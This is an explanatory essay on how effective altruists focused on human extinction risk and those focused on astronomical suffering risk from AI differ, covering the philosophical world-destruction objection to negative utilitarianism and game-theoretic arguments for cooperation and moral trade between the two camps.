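# Reducing extinction risk and reducing suffering risk from AI: the conflict of goals and the norms of cooperation it produced

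## Two goals for the long-term future, and how they can conflict

Most people who work to improve the distant future want above all for humanity to survive and flourish, but a minority give priority to preventing suffering on an enormous scale. Both groups belong largely to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and both accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Their goals can still conflict because most futures with vast suffering are ones in which humanity, or something humanity built, lasted long enough to cause it.

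The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides the case for longtermism into a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that present actions could affect a large majority of all the beings who matter morally. The practical claim is that people can predict those effects well enough to do good on purpose. Sceptics mostly dispute the practical claim, arguing that an action's distant effects may be too uncertain for anyone to know whether it helps. One reply is to look for states of the world that, once entered, last for a very long time, and to steer towards the better ones while there is still a choice. Extinction is the clearest example of such a state, and a permanent dystopia is another. People who prioritise reducing extinction risk and those who prioritise reducing s-risks both rely on this reply.

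### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. The term normally excludes the case where humanity is replaced by descendants it would welcome.

Existential risk, or x-risk, is broader than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in 2002: an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dictatorship that never ends would qualify even if nobody died. The second half of the definition leaves a lot open. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), argues that it is still not completely clear what the notion amounts to, for instance whether the catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value.

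A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for treating it as a separate category in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" groups events that create vast suffering with events that only cause human extinction, although many moral views would rank the two very differently. They also objected that writers often used the term to mean extinction, which left the quality of the future out of the discussion.

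Four imagined futures show how the categories overlap:

- A pandemic kills every human being, and nothing people built goes on to settle space. This is extinction, and so an existential catastrophe, but it isn't an s-risk. The suffering is terrible and it stays on one planet.
- A totalitarian government takes permanent control of the world and keeps many billions of people in slavery-like conditions, generation after generation. This is an s-risk without extinction.
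- A civilisation spreads across the galaxies. Of its members, 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly. Nobody has died out, and on some moral views this future is very good. It is an s-risk all the same, since 1% of an astronomical population is itself an astronomical number.
- An AI system kills all humans and then runs huge numbers of detailed simulations that contain sentient beings, many of them in misery. This is both an extinction and an s-risk.

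Sources disagree about whether the third case is also an existential catastrophe. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, on the grounds that they curtail the potential of intelligent life. MichaelA (2020), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, calls that a common mistake. If a mostly happy galaxy is close to the best that humanity could achieve, then humanity has realised its potential, even with the suffering. But for someone with strongly suffering-focused values, anything short of a near-complete end to suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. MichaelA seems to be right, because what counts as "potential" depends on what one thinks is valuable, and the two camps disagree about that.

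### How the definition of s-risk changed

The definition given above replaced an earlier one. In 2017 Max Daniel gave a talk for the Foundational Research Institute, as the Center on Long-Term Risk was then called, and defined s-risks as risks of astronomical suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The organisation said in December 2019 that this definition might change. The published notes of the talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), now open by defining them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability, and it includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth could do something about.

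Gloor, who had worked at the organisation, gave two reasons for the change in a 2022 comment under the post by MichaelA. First, feedback over several years had been that the old definition was off-putting. It counted a galaxy-wide utopia in which people get an occasional headache as an s-risk, because such a utopia contains more pain in total than Earth ever has, and listeners took this to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia. Nobody at the organisation meant that, according to Gloor. Second, the old definition included risks too small to be a priority even for people who care mainly about suffering, which made s-risks in general look unimportant.

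The new wording creates its own problem, because whether an event counts as an s-risk now depends on unrelated dangers. Suppose an event would cause 100 units of suffering and the expected total from all sources is 50. The event is an s-risk. If new evidence about an unrelated danger then raises the expected total to a million, the event no longer qualifies, though it is exactly as bad as before. The wording is also unclear about disasters that are almost certain to happen, since the expected total already includes them. The sensible reading is that an event is an s-risk if the difference in suffering between the world with it and the world without it is large relative to the expected total. This reading handles near-certain disasters but still depends on unrelated dangers, which is perhaps tolerable in a term meant to pick out priorities.

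It also casts doubt on an example from Althaus and Gloor's 2016 article. They imagined adding 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion, and called this an s-risk but not an x-risk. Under the relative definition, it is an s-risk only if 10^25 unhappy beings is a lot compared with what one expected anyway.

### Where suffering on that scale might come from

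The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by cause in its beginner's guide, following a typology by the researcher Tobias Baumann. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, the most efficient way for a powerful civilisation to do its computing, or to simulate the evolution of life, might involve minds that suffer, and the civilisation might not care enough to choose another way. Agential s-risks involve intent. A sadistic dictator might gain control of advanced technology, or AI systems with opposed goals might threaten and harm each other in a conflict. The agential class also includes the near miss, in which developers give an AI almost the right goals and the remaining error produces more suffering than random goals would. Natural s-risks occur without an agent causing them, for example if wild animals suffer on many other planets and nobody intervenes.

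The guide's main precedent for s-risks is factory farming. Farmers have slaughtered at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020, though nobody wanted the animals to suffer. This supports the claim that technology can multiply suffering as a by-product of ordinary aims, but it gives no probability for suffering on a cosmic scale. According to the guide, direct evidence is lacking, and the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Its case for working on them rests on how bad they would be, how few people work on them, and the possibility that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than building a utopia.

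### Suffering-focused ethics and negative utilitarianism

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, above all intense suffering. The usual contrast is with classical utilitarianism, which subtracts total suffering from total happiness, so that enough happiness can make up for suffering.

Negative utilitarianism is the best-known and most extreme suffering-focused view, and critics often treat it as if it were the only one. In the form that the guide describes, it gives intense suffering lexical priority, meaning that other considerations matter only when choosing between acts that add equal amounts of such suffering. An act that adds none is therefore always better than one that adds some, however much happiness the second would bring. Other suffering-focused views are less strict. Some hold only that an increase in suffering needs a large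 amount of good to justify it.

The Asymmetry, a principle about creating new lives, also leads to similar conclusions. It holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. Someone can accept this without thinking that relieving suffering matters more than making existing people happier. The principle still implies that filling the galaxies with happy beings would be at best neutral, and that it would be a disaster to fill even a small part of them with miserable ones.

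People with suffering-focused views also need not be utilitarians. They can recognise rights, promises and duties towards people who want other things from the future. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk says in *About us* that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, but that it pursues this within a "commonsensical value pluralism" and with an emphasis on cooperation.

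### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Suffering-focused ethics is a position about values, but what a person should work on also depends on facts. The literature has a second pair of terms for views about what to work on. A view is downside-focused if, given what its holder believes about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends securing very good ones.

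A little arithmetic shows how facts and values combine. Let H be the happiness one expects if humanity survives and S the suffering, measured on scales that treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equal in size. Let k be the number of units of happiness that it takes, on one's own moral view, to outweigh one unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor call k the normative exchange rate, and in their 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk they give the condition under which preventing extinction is good by one's own values:

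H / S > k

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (k = 1) and expects a thousand times more happiness than suffering would consider survival clearly good. With the same forecast, someone with k = 100 would agree, but someone with k = 10,000 would not. Someone with k = 1 would also disagree if they expected more suffering than happiness. No finite k can represent a strict negative utilitarian's view, so for them the condition fails if they expect any intense suffering. Forecasts of the ratio of happiness to suffering vary enormously. Althaus and Gloor mention that notable effective altruists had put it at 1,000,000 to 1 in conversation. Althaus and Gloor thought that far too high, although they also expected more happiness than suffering overall.

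Passing this test doesn't settle what to work on. A person may be glad that humanity survives and still conclude that an extra year of work does more good when spent on preventing the worst futures, because so few others are doing it. Preventing a terrible future may also be easier than securing a good one, if a good future needs many things to go right at once and a terrible one needs only one or two to go wrong. So someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight can still be downside-focused. Likewise, an upside-focused person need not think that happiness matters more than suffering, only that there is more good within reach than bad to prevent. Someone who considers reducing extreme suffering a hundred or a thousand times more important than creating the best possible happiness will usually be downside-focused, but at lower ratios the answer depends on the details.

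Downside-focused longtermists concentrate on the worst futures for a related reason. In a simple example, life on Earth continues as it is in a tenth of possible futures, and a civilisation fills space with miserable beings in another tenth. Turning the whole first group into paradise would remove one planet's worth of suffering from each of those futures, but making the second group even one percentage point less likely would prevent vastly more.

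### The conflict

Human extinction would rule out most of the best possible futures and most of the worst. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, where a few tickets are utopias, many are mixed, and some contain unprecedented suffering. Someone who cares a great deal about creating happy lives wants as many tickets as possible, while someone who cares mainly about suffering finds the lottery less attractive and would rather remove the worst tickets. A vaccine that stops a pandemic which would have killed everyone can therefore be a triumph on one view and a doubtful gain on another, which is why critics have charged that suffering-focused ethics favours extinction. The conflict is sharpest over measures that change only the odds of survival, but few real measures do only that. Work that makes the world more stable, for instance,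 may both help humanity survive and make the future that follows less cruel.

Althaus and Gloor urged people who share their values to work closely with those trying to prevent extinction, and did not conclude that anyone should oppose such efforts. This is an instance of moral cooperation, which means giving weight to the aims of people with other values even when one's own values alone give no reason to.

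### The organisations

The main s-risk organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work in the first year, and its expenses in 2014 were $28,422. FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. It took its current name in 2020, and its operations moved to an independent charity in London at the end of 2021. EAF ceased operations in 2025. CLR now focuses on worst-case risks from advanced AI, especially harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

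The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organisation, works more on moral philosophy and politics, including arguments for suffering-focused ethics and changes to political systems that might make compromise easier.

The existential-risk community is much larger. Its research centres have included the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Both also looked into ways of preventing s-risks, though much less than CLR did, according to GreaterWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*. The largest funder of existential-risk work within effective altruism is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which CLR lists among its own donors.

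## The world-destruction objection, from 1958 to its modern replies

The suspicion that suffering-focused ethics favours extinction goes back to an endnote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where the philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian formula "maximise happiness" with "minimise suffering". He held that all moral urgency comes from the urgency of suffering, and that promoting happiness is "in any case much less urgent" than helping people who suffer.

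Popper's reasons were largely political. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he feared that rulers who try to make people happy would impose their own idea of happiness and excuse present misery as necessary for a better future. He also thought that people agree more readily about evils such as poverty, war and disease than about what would make them happier. In the endnote, he called the principle "admittedly not the only one", and he set it beside tolerance for the tolerant and resistance to tyranny.

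### Smart's ruler

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note published in *Mind* in 1958, R. N. Smart treated Popper's formula as a theory of right action. Smart imagined a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly. Everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so ending their lives would reduce suffering. The formula therefore makes this the ruler's duty, yet "we should assuredly regard such an action as wicked". Smart thought ordinary utilitarians could explain why by pointing to the happiness in the lives the ruler would cut short.

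Smart foresaw that Popper might appeal to the other two principles, since this "benevolent world-exploder" is surely a tyrant. He answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and here there would be no long run. He added that if the ban on tyranny is a principle in its own right, it conflicts with minimising suffering, and anyone who takes minimising suffering seriously should give it priority over the ban. This last step is weak, because a person who holds three principles need not give the same one priority in every conflict.

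According to the philosopher Toby Ord in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that Smart's conclusion probably would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed about Popper, writing in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should stop readers from taking Popper for a negative utilitarian in that sense. The objection therefore never really applied to Popper, its first target. It was also not entirely new in 1958. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, in *The world destruction argument* (2019), traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own moral theory in 1955.

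### The premises, and who accepts them

Smart's conclusion needs four premises:

1. An act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome.
2. An outcome is better the less suffering it contains, and nothing good can make up for suffering.
3. A painless death adds nothing bad to the total.
4. Ending all life would leave less suffering than any alternative.

Together, these premises imply that ending all life would be right. Critics add that it would plainly be wrong, so at least one premise must be false, and they usually reject the one about suffering. But the false premise could be a different one, and people with suffering-focused views disagree among themselves about the first three.

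| View | Outcomes alone decide what is right | Nothing good outweighs suffering | Painless death adds nothing bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism about experiences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but counting frustrated wishes as bad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold view: no happiness outweighs the worst suffering | Yes | For the worst suffering | Yes |
| Weak negative utilitarianism: suffering counts for more | Yes | No | Yes |
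| Priority for suffering among several values | Varies | No | Varies |
| Priority for suffering, limited by rights and duties | No | Varies | Varies |

People who believe in rights or duties have the clearest answer to the objection: the ruler would violate everyone's right not to be killed, however the consequences add up. But this answers only the charge about killing. A right not to be killed doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to prevent extinction by an asteroid, and someone could be horrified by Smart's ruler while thinking that a natural end to life would be no great loss. That milder attitude is what divides the two camps over where to send money.

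Counting people's wish to live does not reliably answer the objection unless that wish limits what others may do, as a right does. Knutsson (2016), in an essay answering Ord, gives the example of a 25-year-old with many plans whose life goal is to reduce suffering. If disrupted life projects are very bad for a person, it may be better for her to die at 85 than at 30, even though she will suffer in between. Killing her would then harm her, and killing everyone would inflict billions of such harms. But the ruler would inflict them only once, while many further generations would also contain disrupted lives and other suffering, so someone who simply adds everything up could still side with the ruler.

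Someone with several values avoids the objection if the other values carry enough weight. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, for instance, called himself "sort of negative utilitarian" but also regarded some things as bad that need not involve suffering. Weak negative utilitarians side with the ruler only if the expected happiness is too small, at their exchange rate, to make up for the expected suffering. The threshold view helps little, since almost any realistic future contains some suffering of the worst kind. The Asymmetry doesn't help much either if outcomes alone decide what is right, because the happiness of people who already exist is then weighed against the misery of everyone who would be born later.

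### Ord's essay and the replies

Ord wrote his essay for friends in effective altruism who, to his surprise, called themselves negative utilitarians. He endorses Smart's objection and adds several of his own, most of them aimed at one version of the view.

He argues against the version on which only suffering counts by imagining a utopia with no suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to. Letting happiness break ties solves that case, but preventing a single pinprick would still justify the same loss.

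The threshold view avoids the pinprick, so Ord gives a continuity argument against it. Take a series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, say m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ times, then

badness of agony = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × badness of a pinprick

and the product is finite. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick. If the value of happiness can grow without limit, some larger amount outweighs the agony, even the agony of a million people. To keep the threshold, one has to accept a sudden jump somewhere in the series of pains or in the number of people who suffer them, or else a limit on how much good happiness can do.

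His last argument, which he considers the main one, applies to every version. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to a person's well-being. The trade benefits everyone, but anyone who holds that suffering matters more than twice as much as happiness must call it wrong and prevent it.

Knutsson's reply disputes the jump. He points out that there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and the boundary between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't may be vague in the same way. He also suggests that the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If it can never exceed a million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of two million. This looks like one of the drawbacks Ord had already listed, though it seems less strange when stated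 with numbers than Ord made it sound.

Knutsson answers the argument about trades that benefit everybody by saying that a unit of suffering may be worse for a person than a unit of happiness is good for her, in which case the trade would not be in anyone's interest. He adds that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus, are poor because exercise and punctuality also prevent suffering. A better example would be someone who accepts a day of illness in a paid medical trial so that she can drink champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine, and advising her to decline seems reasonable. This reply works for small pleasures, but it is much less convincing for someone who would gladly go through pain for something she considers the best part of her life.

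Knutsson names several philosophers who held negative utilitarianism or something close to it, including Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger, though Ord had written that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who ever had. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", but they also endorsed the world-destruction objection and used it to choose among the views in that family. Magnus Vinding also corrected Ord about the view's support in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2022), and noted that expressing such views can damage a career. Other published replies include Contestabile's *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian* (2016) and one by the philosopher David Pearce.

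Ord does call it "perfectly reasonable" to give happiness and suffering equal weight and still think that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good.

### The replacement argument

Knutsson's paper argues that the objection also applies to the utilitarians who use it. He put a draft online in September 2017 (Knutsson 2017), and the journal *Inquiry* published the paper in August 2019. Knutsson (2019) recounts elsewhere that a director of the Effective Altruism Foundation asked him a month before publication whether he had considered changing the paper's title or abstract.

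Critics had long said that traditional, or classical, utilitarianism also permits painlessly killing everyone, provided that equally happy new beings take their place. In 1984, the philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument as one reason many philosophers had rejected the theory. According to Knutsson, it has barely appeared in the academic literature since, while the objection to negative utilitarianism is still regularly used.

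Some invented numbers show how the two theories lead to different conclusions. The numbers cover all future happiness and suffering, and the deaths are painless.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies and nobody replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and a larger, happier population replaces them | 300 | 120 | 180 |

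A strict negative utilitarian prefers the empty world, while a traditional utilitarian prefers the replacement. If the only choice is between living on and replacement, the traditional utilitarian has to endorse killing everyone, and the negative utilitarian has to oppose the replacement because it would triple suffering. Traditional utilitarianism also favours the empty world whenever the future holds more suffering than happiness, even if the people alive now are happy.

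A traditional utilitarian might reply that her theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson objects that "fewer" is meaningless without a way to count possible situations. That seems right, and extreme cases don't clearly favour either theory. In a paradise that contains one mild headache, negative utilitarianism requires killing everyone. In a paradise with no suffering, it permits killing everyone but doesn't require it, because total suffering is zero either way. Traditional utilitarianism forbids the killing in both cases unless slightly happier replacements are available, in which case it requires it.

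She might also say that replacement at least leaves a flourishing world behind. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that humans will one day step down in favour of happier successors and imagines a sky in which every star is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson finds killing people to replace them worse than killing them to prevent harm. He argues that killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Creating new, happier beings does not seem to him enough to justify so serious an act.

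The police example supports Knutsson less than he suggests. The officer kills an attacker to protect other people, while Smart's ruler kills the people he claims to spare, along with everyone who wanted to go on living. Putting down an injured animal is a closer comparison, but most people are not suffering like that and would refuse to be killed. Knutsson's verdict may also rest partly on his view that positive well-being doesn't exist, which few of his opponents share. Without that view, the two implications look about equally bad.

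That is enough for his main conclusion, which is only comparative. A person who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler, and then adopts traditional utilitarianism, needs to explain why replacement is easier to accept, and Ord's essay doesn't explain this. The parallel doesn't show that negative utilitarianism is true, and it has no force against someone who rejects both theories because both permit killing innocent people. If anything, it suggests that the problem is the premise that outcomes alone decide what is right, rather than the priority given to suffering. Both camps in the dispute over the long-term future include people who accept that premise and people who don't.

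### From the theory to what people should do

Even a strict negative utilitarian has to ask whether ending all life would leave less suffering, and Smart stipulated that it would. Ord makes a similar assumption when he writes that negative utilitarians should prefer the health system that saves the fewest lives and should copy failed states such as North Korea. Knutsson replies that someone who took over Sweden's health service and made it more like North Korea's would almost certainly increase suffering.

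Suffering-focused authors have made the same point about extinction. Vinding's 2015 book is subtitled *Why Negative Utilitarians Should Not Aim for Extinction*. If humans alone died out, wild animals would go on starving and falling ill, with nobody left who might one day help them. Another civilisation could evolve on Earth and treat sentient beings worse than humans would. The main consideration on the other side is that an extinct humanity can't spread suffering into space, and Knutsson leaves open which side is stronger. But Smart's guarantees wouldn't hold for a real attempt. A failed attempt would cause terrible suffering and leave the survivors in a more violent world, and even planning one would destroy the trust that people who want to reduce suffering need from everybody else.

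Most of these authors base their opposition on ordinary moral limits on killing as well as on such forecasts. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argues that if the distant effects of actions are unknowable, no calculation counts against living by high standards of character, which removes the usual excuse for setting them aside.

Strict consequentialists can try to rule out the killing indirectly. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that utilitarians do the most good if they train themselves to follow ordinary moral rules rather than calculate case by case, and a person with such habits would never do what Smart's ruler does. Knutsson doesn't think this answers the objection. The killing would still count as right whenever it minimised suffering, and with stakes this large, a utilitarian might feel entitled to calculate again. He notes that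 a traditional utilitarian who relies on Hare to rule out replacement has the same problem.

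## The case for cooperating with people of other values, 2013 to 2017

Moral limits on killing forbid what Smart's ruler would do, but they don't settle how people who want to reduce suffering should treat everyone else's plans for the future. Such people could, without hurting anybody, campaign against space settlement or try to turn donors away from work on reducing extinction risk. Between 2013 and 2017, several writers made arguments that count against this even for someone who cares only about suffering. Most of these arguments rest on the claim that each side gets more of what it wants if it helps the other, so they don't depend on sympathy for the other side's values. The 2019 guidelines cite some of the texts that make these arguments.

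### Compromise instead of a fight for control

Brian Tomasik, who pioneered concern for the suffering of wild animals, set out the basic argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (July 2013). In its main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to a group and defeat is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

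The groups could instead make a deal. The welfarists would remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robots or simulated animals that don't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning, so each side would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

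The deal works because each side cares about some things more than others and can secure those first. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve. If A is what the animal welfarists get and D is what the deep ecologists get, the best available deals satisfy

D = 100 − A²/100

The ecologists lose very little from their first concessions to the welfarists. They lose 1 point when A rises from 0 to 10, but 19 points when it rises from 90 to 100.

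Now suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. They will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, and the welfarists will refuse any deal worth less than 20. Many deals still satisfy both, and Tomasik picks one with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. These are some of the deals he calculates:

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product |
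|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.72 | 80 | 24.72 | 0 | 0 |

The bargain gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the stronger side gets far more of what it wants. Tomasik writes that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power" and sees no way to avoid this.

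Many people will find it hard to accept a bargain that favors the powerful as a basis for ethics. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) gives the example of an employee whose boss considers it unacceptable to wait for him, which seems to count the boss's interests at least seven times as much as the employee's. If morality were this kind of bargain, it would demand very little of the rich and a lot of the poor. But the post also notes that such a rule could demand a lot of the powerful, because the rich would have to give a gift if it helped the poor a hundred times as much as it hurt the rich.

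The same is true on Tomasik's curve, where weak groups gain the most in proportion. With a 5% chance of winning, the welfarists would get nearly 15 under Nash's rule, almost three times what they could expect from a fight, and the ecologists would still get about 98. People who prioritize preventing suffering are in roughly this position, since they are a small minority of those who work on the long-term future. A bargain could give them the changes that least set back other people's goals, though not an equal say. How much they gain depends on the shape of the curve, and Tomasik chose this one only as an illustration.

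He does give a reason to expect something like it. People who want to fill the universe with happy minds need stars and planets, while negative utilitarians, who have no such use for them, want others to avoid computations that suffer. Negative utilitarians could give up resources they might otherwise have controlled in exchange for others using painless methods that need slightly more resources.

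Some agents would still prefer to gamble. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter gives her only a quarter of the possible value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it gives her half in expectation. Two groups with mutually exclusive goals and no aversion to risk also gain nothing from a guaranteed split. Tomasik's example is a faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples.

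Groups that could gain from a deal may also fail to reach one. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each then demands at least 70, but no point on the curve gives both sides more than about 62. Tomasik lists overconfidence as one possible reason that opposing campaigns keep spending money to cancel each other out. A deal also needs enforcement, which is difficult during a race to build AI and harder once one side has won and faces no opposition. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the future is before anyone spreads into space, although a deal made then would hold only if AI systems kept the agreed goals for billions of years. But a movement that expects to grow has a reason to wait, and he would not want people concerned about wild animals to settle early for too little.

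### The Emacs and Vi example

Most conflicts between altruists with different values are smaller and recurring. Tomasik discussed these in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He used supporters of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, as stand-ins to avoid naming real groups.

Both clubs have a booth at an effective altruism fair, and both want people to sign up for their mailing lists. An hour spent on organising the fair brings 10 signups to each club. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 signups and brings the other club none. Each club considers the other's editor harmful, so it measures success as

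own signups − ½ × the rival's signups

An hour of organising is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the Emacs club, and an hour on its own booth is worth 15. The table shows the results for both clubs, with Emacs first.

| | Vi helps organise | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs works on its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever Vi does, Emacs gets 10 more by working on its own booth than by helping. It gets 20 instead of 10 if Vi helps, and 7.5 instead of −2.5 if Vi doesn't. The same is true for Vi, so both clubs neglect the fair and get 7.5 each, though they could have had 10 each if both had helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

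The calculation changes if the fair takes place every year with no fixed end. Each club can then help for as long as the other does and threaten never to help again after a betrayal. Tomasik discusses repetition without a formula, but his numbers are enough for the standard calculation. Let w be the weight a club gives to next year compared with this year, which covers both its patience and the chance that there will be another fair. Helping brings 10 every year. Defecting brings 20 once and 7.5 in every later year. Helping is at least as good if

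10 / (1 − w) ≥ 20 + 7.5w / (1 − w)

which simplifies to

w ≥ (20 − 10) / (20 − 7.5) = 0.8

A perfectly patient club should therefore help if each fair has at least an 80% chance of being followed by another. The threshold is high because a betrayal gains 10 immediately, while continued cooperation gains only 2.5 a year more than mutual neglect.

The threshold also depends on how much each club minds the other's signups. If neither minded, the threshold would fall to 0.5. If each subtracted all of its rival's signups from its own, the threshold would be 1, and no threat could sustain cooperation, because whatever one club gained the other would lose. So this argument supports cooperation between people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to prevent suffering only if their goals are not too strongly opposed.

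Tomasik gives several other arguments for a general habit of cooperation, though he describes them as weak. People feel gratitude and often return favours even when they have nothing more to gain. A reputation for fairness reaches groups that were never involved. Cooperation strengthens a norm that benefits everybody, and a person may one day come to share the values she now rejects. His rule is to help other value systems whenever they would gain a lot and one would lose little, and to give up small benefits that would seriously harm them.

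The rule applies more strongly when the other group is powerful, and it stops applying when that group works against you. Help can resume once the group cooperates again. Tomasik thinks Barack Obama got this wrong by continuing to make concessions to Republicans while getting nothing in return. A small group will find these conditions harder to enforce, because a large group may hardly notice that the small one has stopped helping. Tomasik adds that others may not reward your help if they assume you simply share their cause.

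He then applies the rule to space colonisation. He argues that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept other people's ambition to settle space if those people work harder to reduce the suffering it would cause. Supporters of colonisation, he says, should focus on making it humane and well governed instead of making it more likely. After 2019, people began to dispute whether this exchange is fair.

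Most of these reasons apply only when others can see what you do. Suppose one club only pretends to help, and instead works on its own booth and collects 20 every year until the other finds out. With w at 0.9, cheating is the better strategy unless the chance of discovery is at least about 44% a year. Tomasik nonetheless advises against cheating in secret, because a single slip can ruin a reputation and deceivers often give themselves away without realising it. He thinks it is best to become someone who really wants to help, and admits that there may be "a little bit of faith" in this. The risk of discovery protects cooperation better in published essays, where hostility is hard to hide, than in private advice to a donor, where hiding it is much easier.

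### Moral trade and the problem of trust

Toby Ord, who had argued against negative utilitarianism in 2013, gave a more general account of such bargains in *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015). He defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Neither would have made the sacrifice alone, and both think the deal makes the world better.

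Trade is possible even between people who directly oppose each other on an issue. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can make sense even if they disagree considerably about the facts. If each believes that their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other, each sees the two original gifts as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. Both should still trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Similarly, a donor who wants to speed up space settlement and a donor who wants to slow it down could both pay for research on making a future civilisation humane.

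Trade of this kind depends on two sorts of trust. The first, which Ord calls factual trust, is confidence that the other person will keep the agreement. The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) discussed this problem while Ord was still developing the idea. Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, and both of them have to keep checking after the first week. Ord suggests looking at donation receipts, ending the deal if someone cheats, or having both people put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

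A footnote in his paper points out a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping one's side of it is wrong. A person who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a more reliable partner. The problem applies to both strict negative utilitarians and the classical utilitarians they might trade with.

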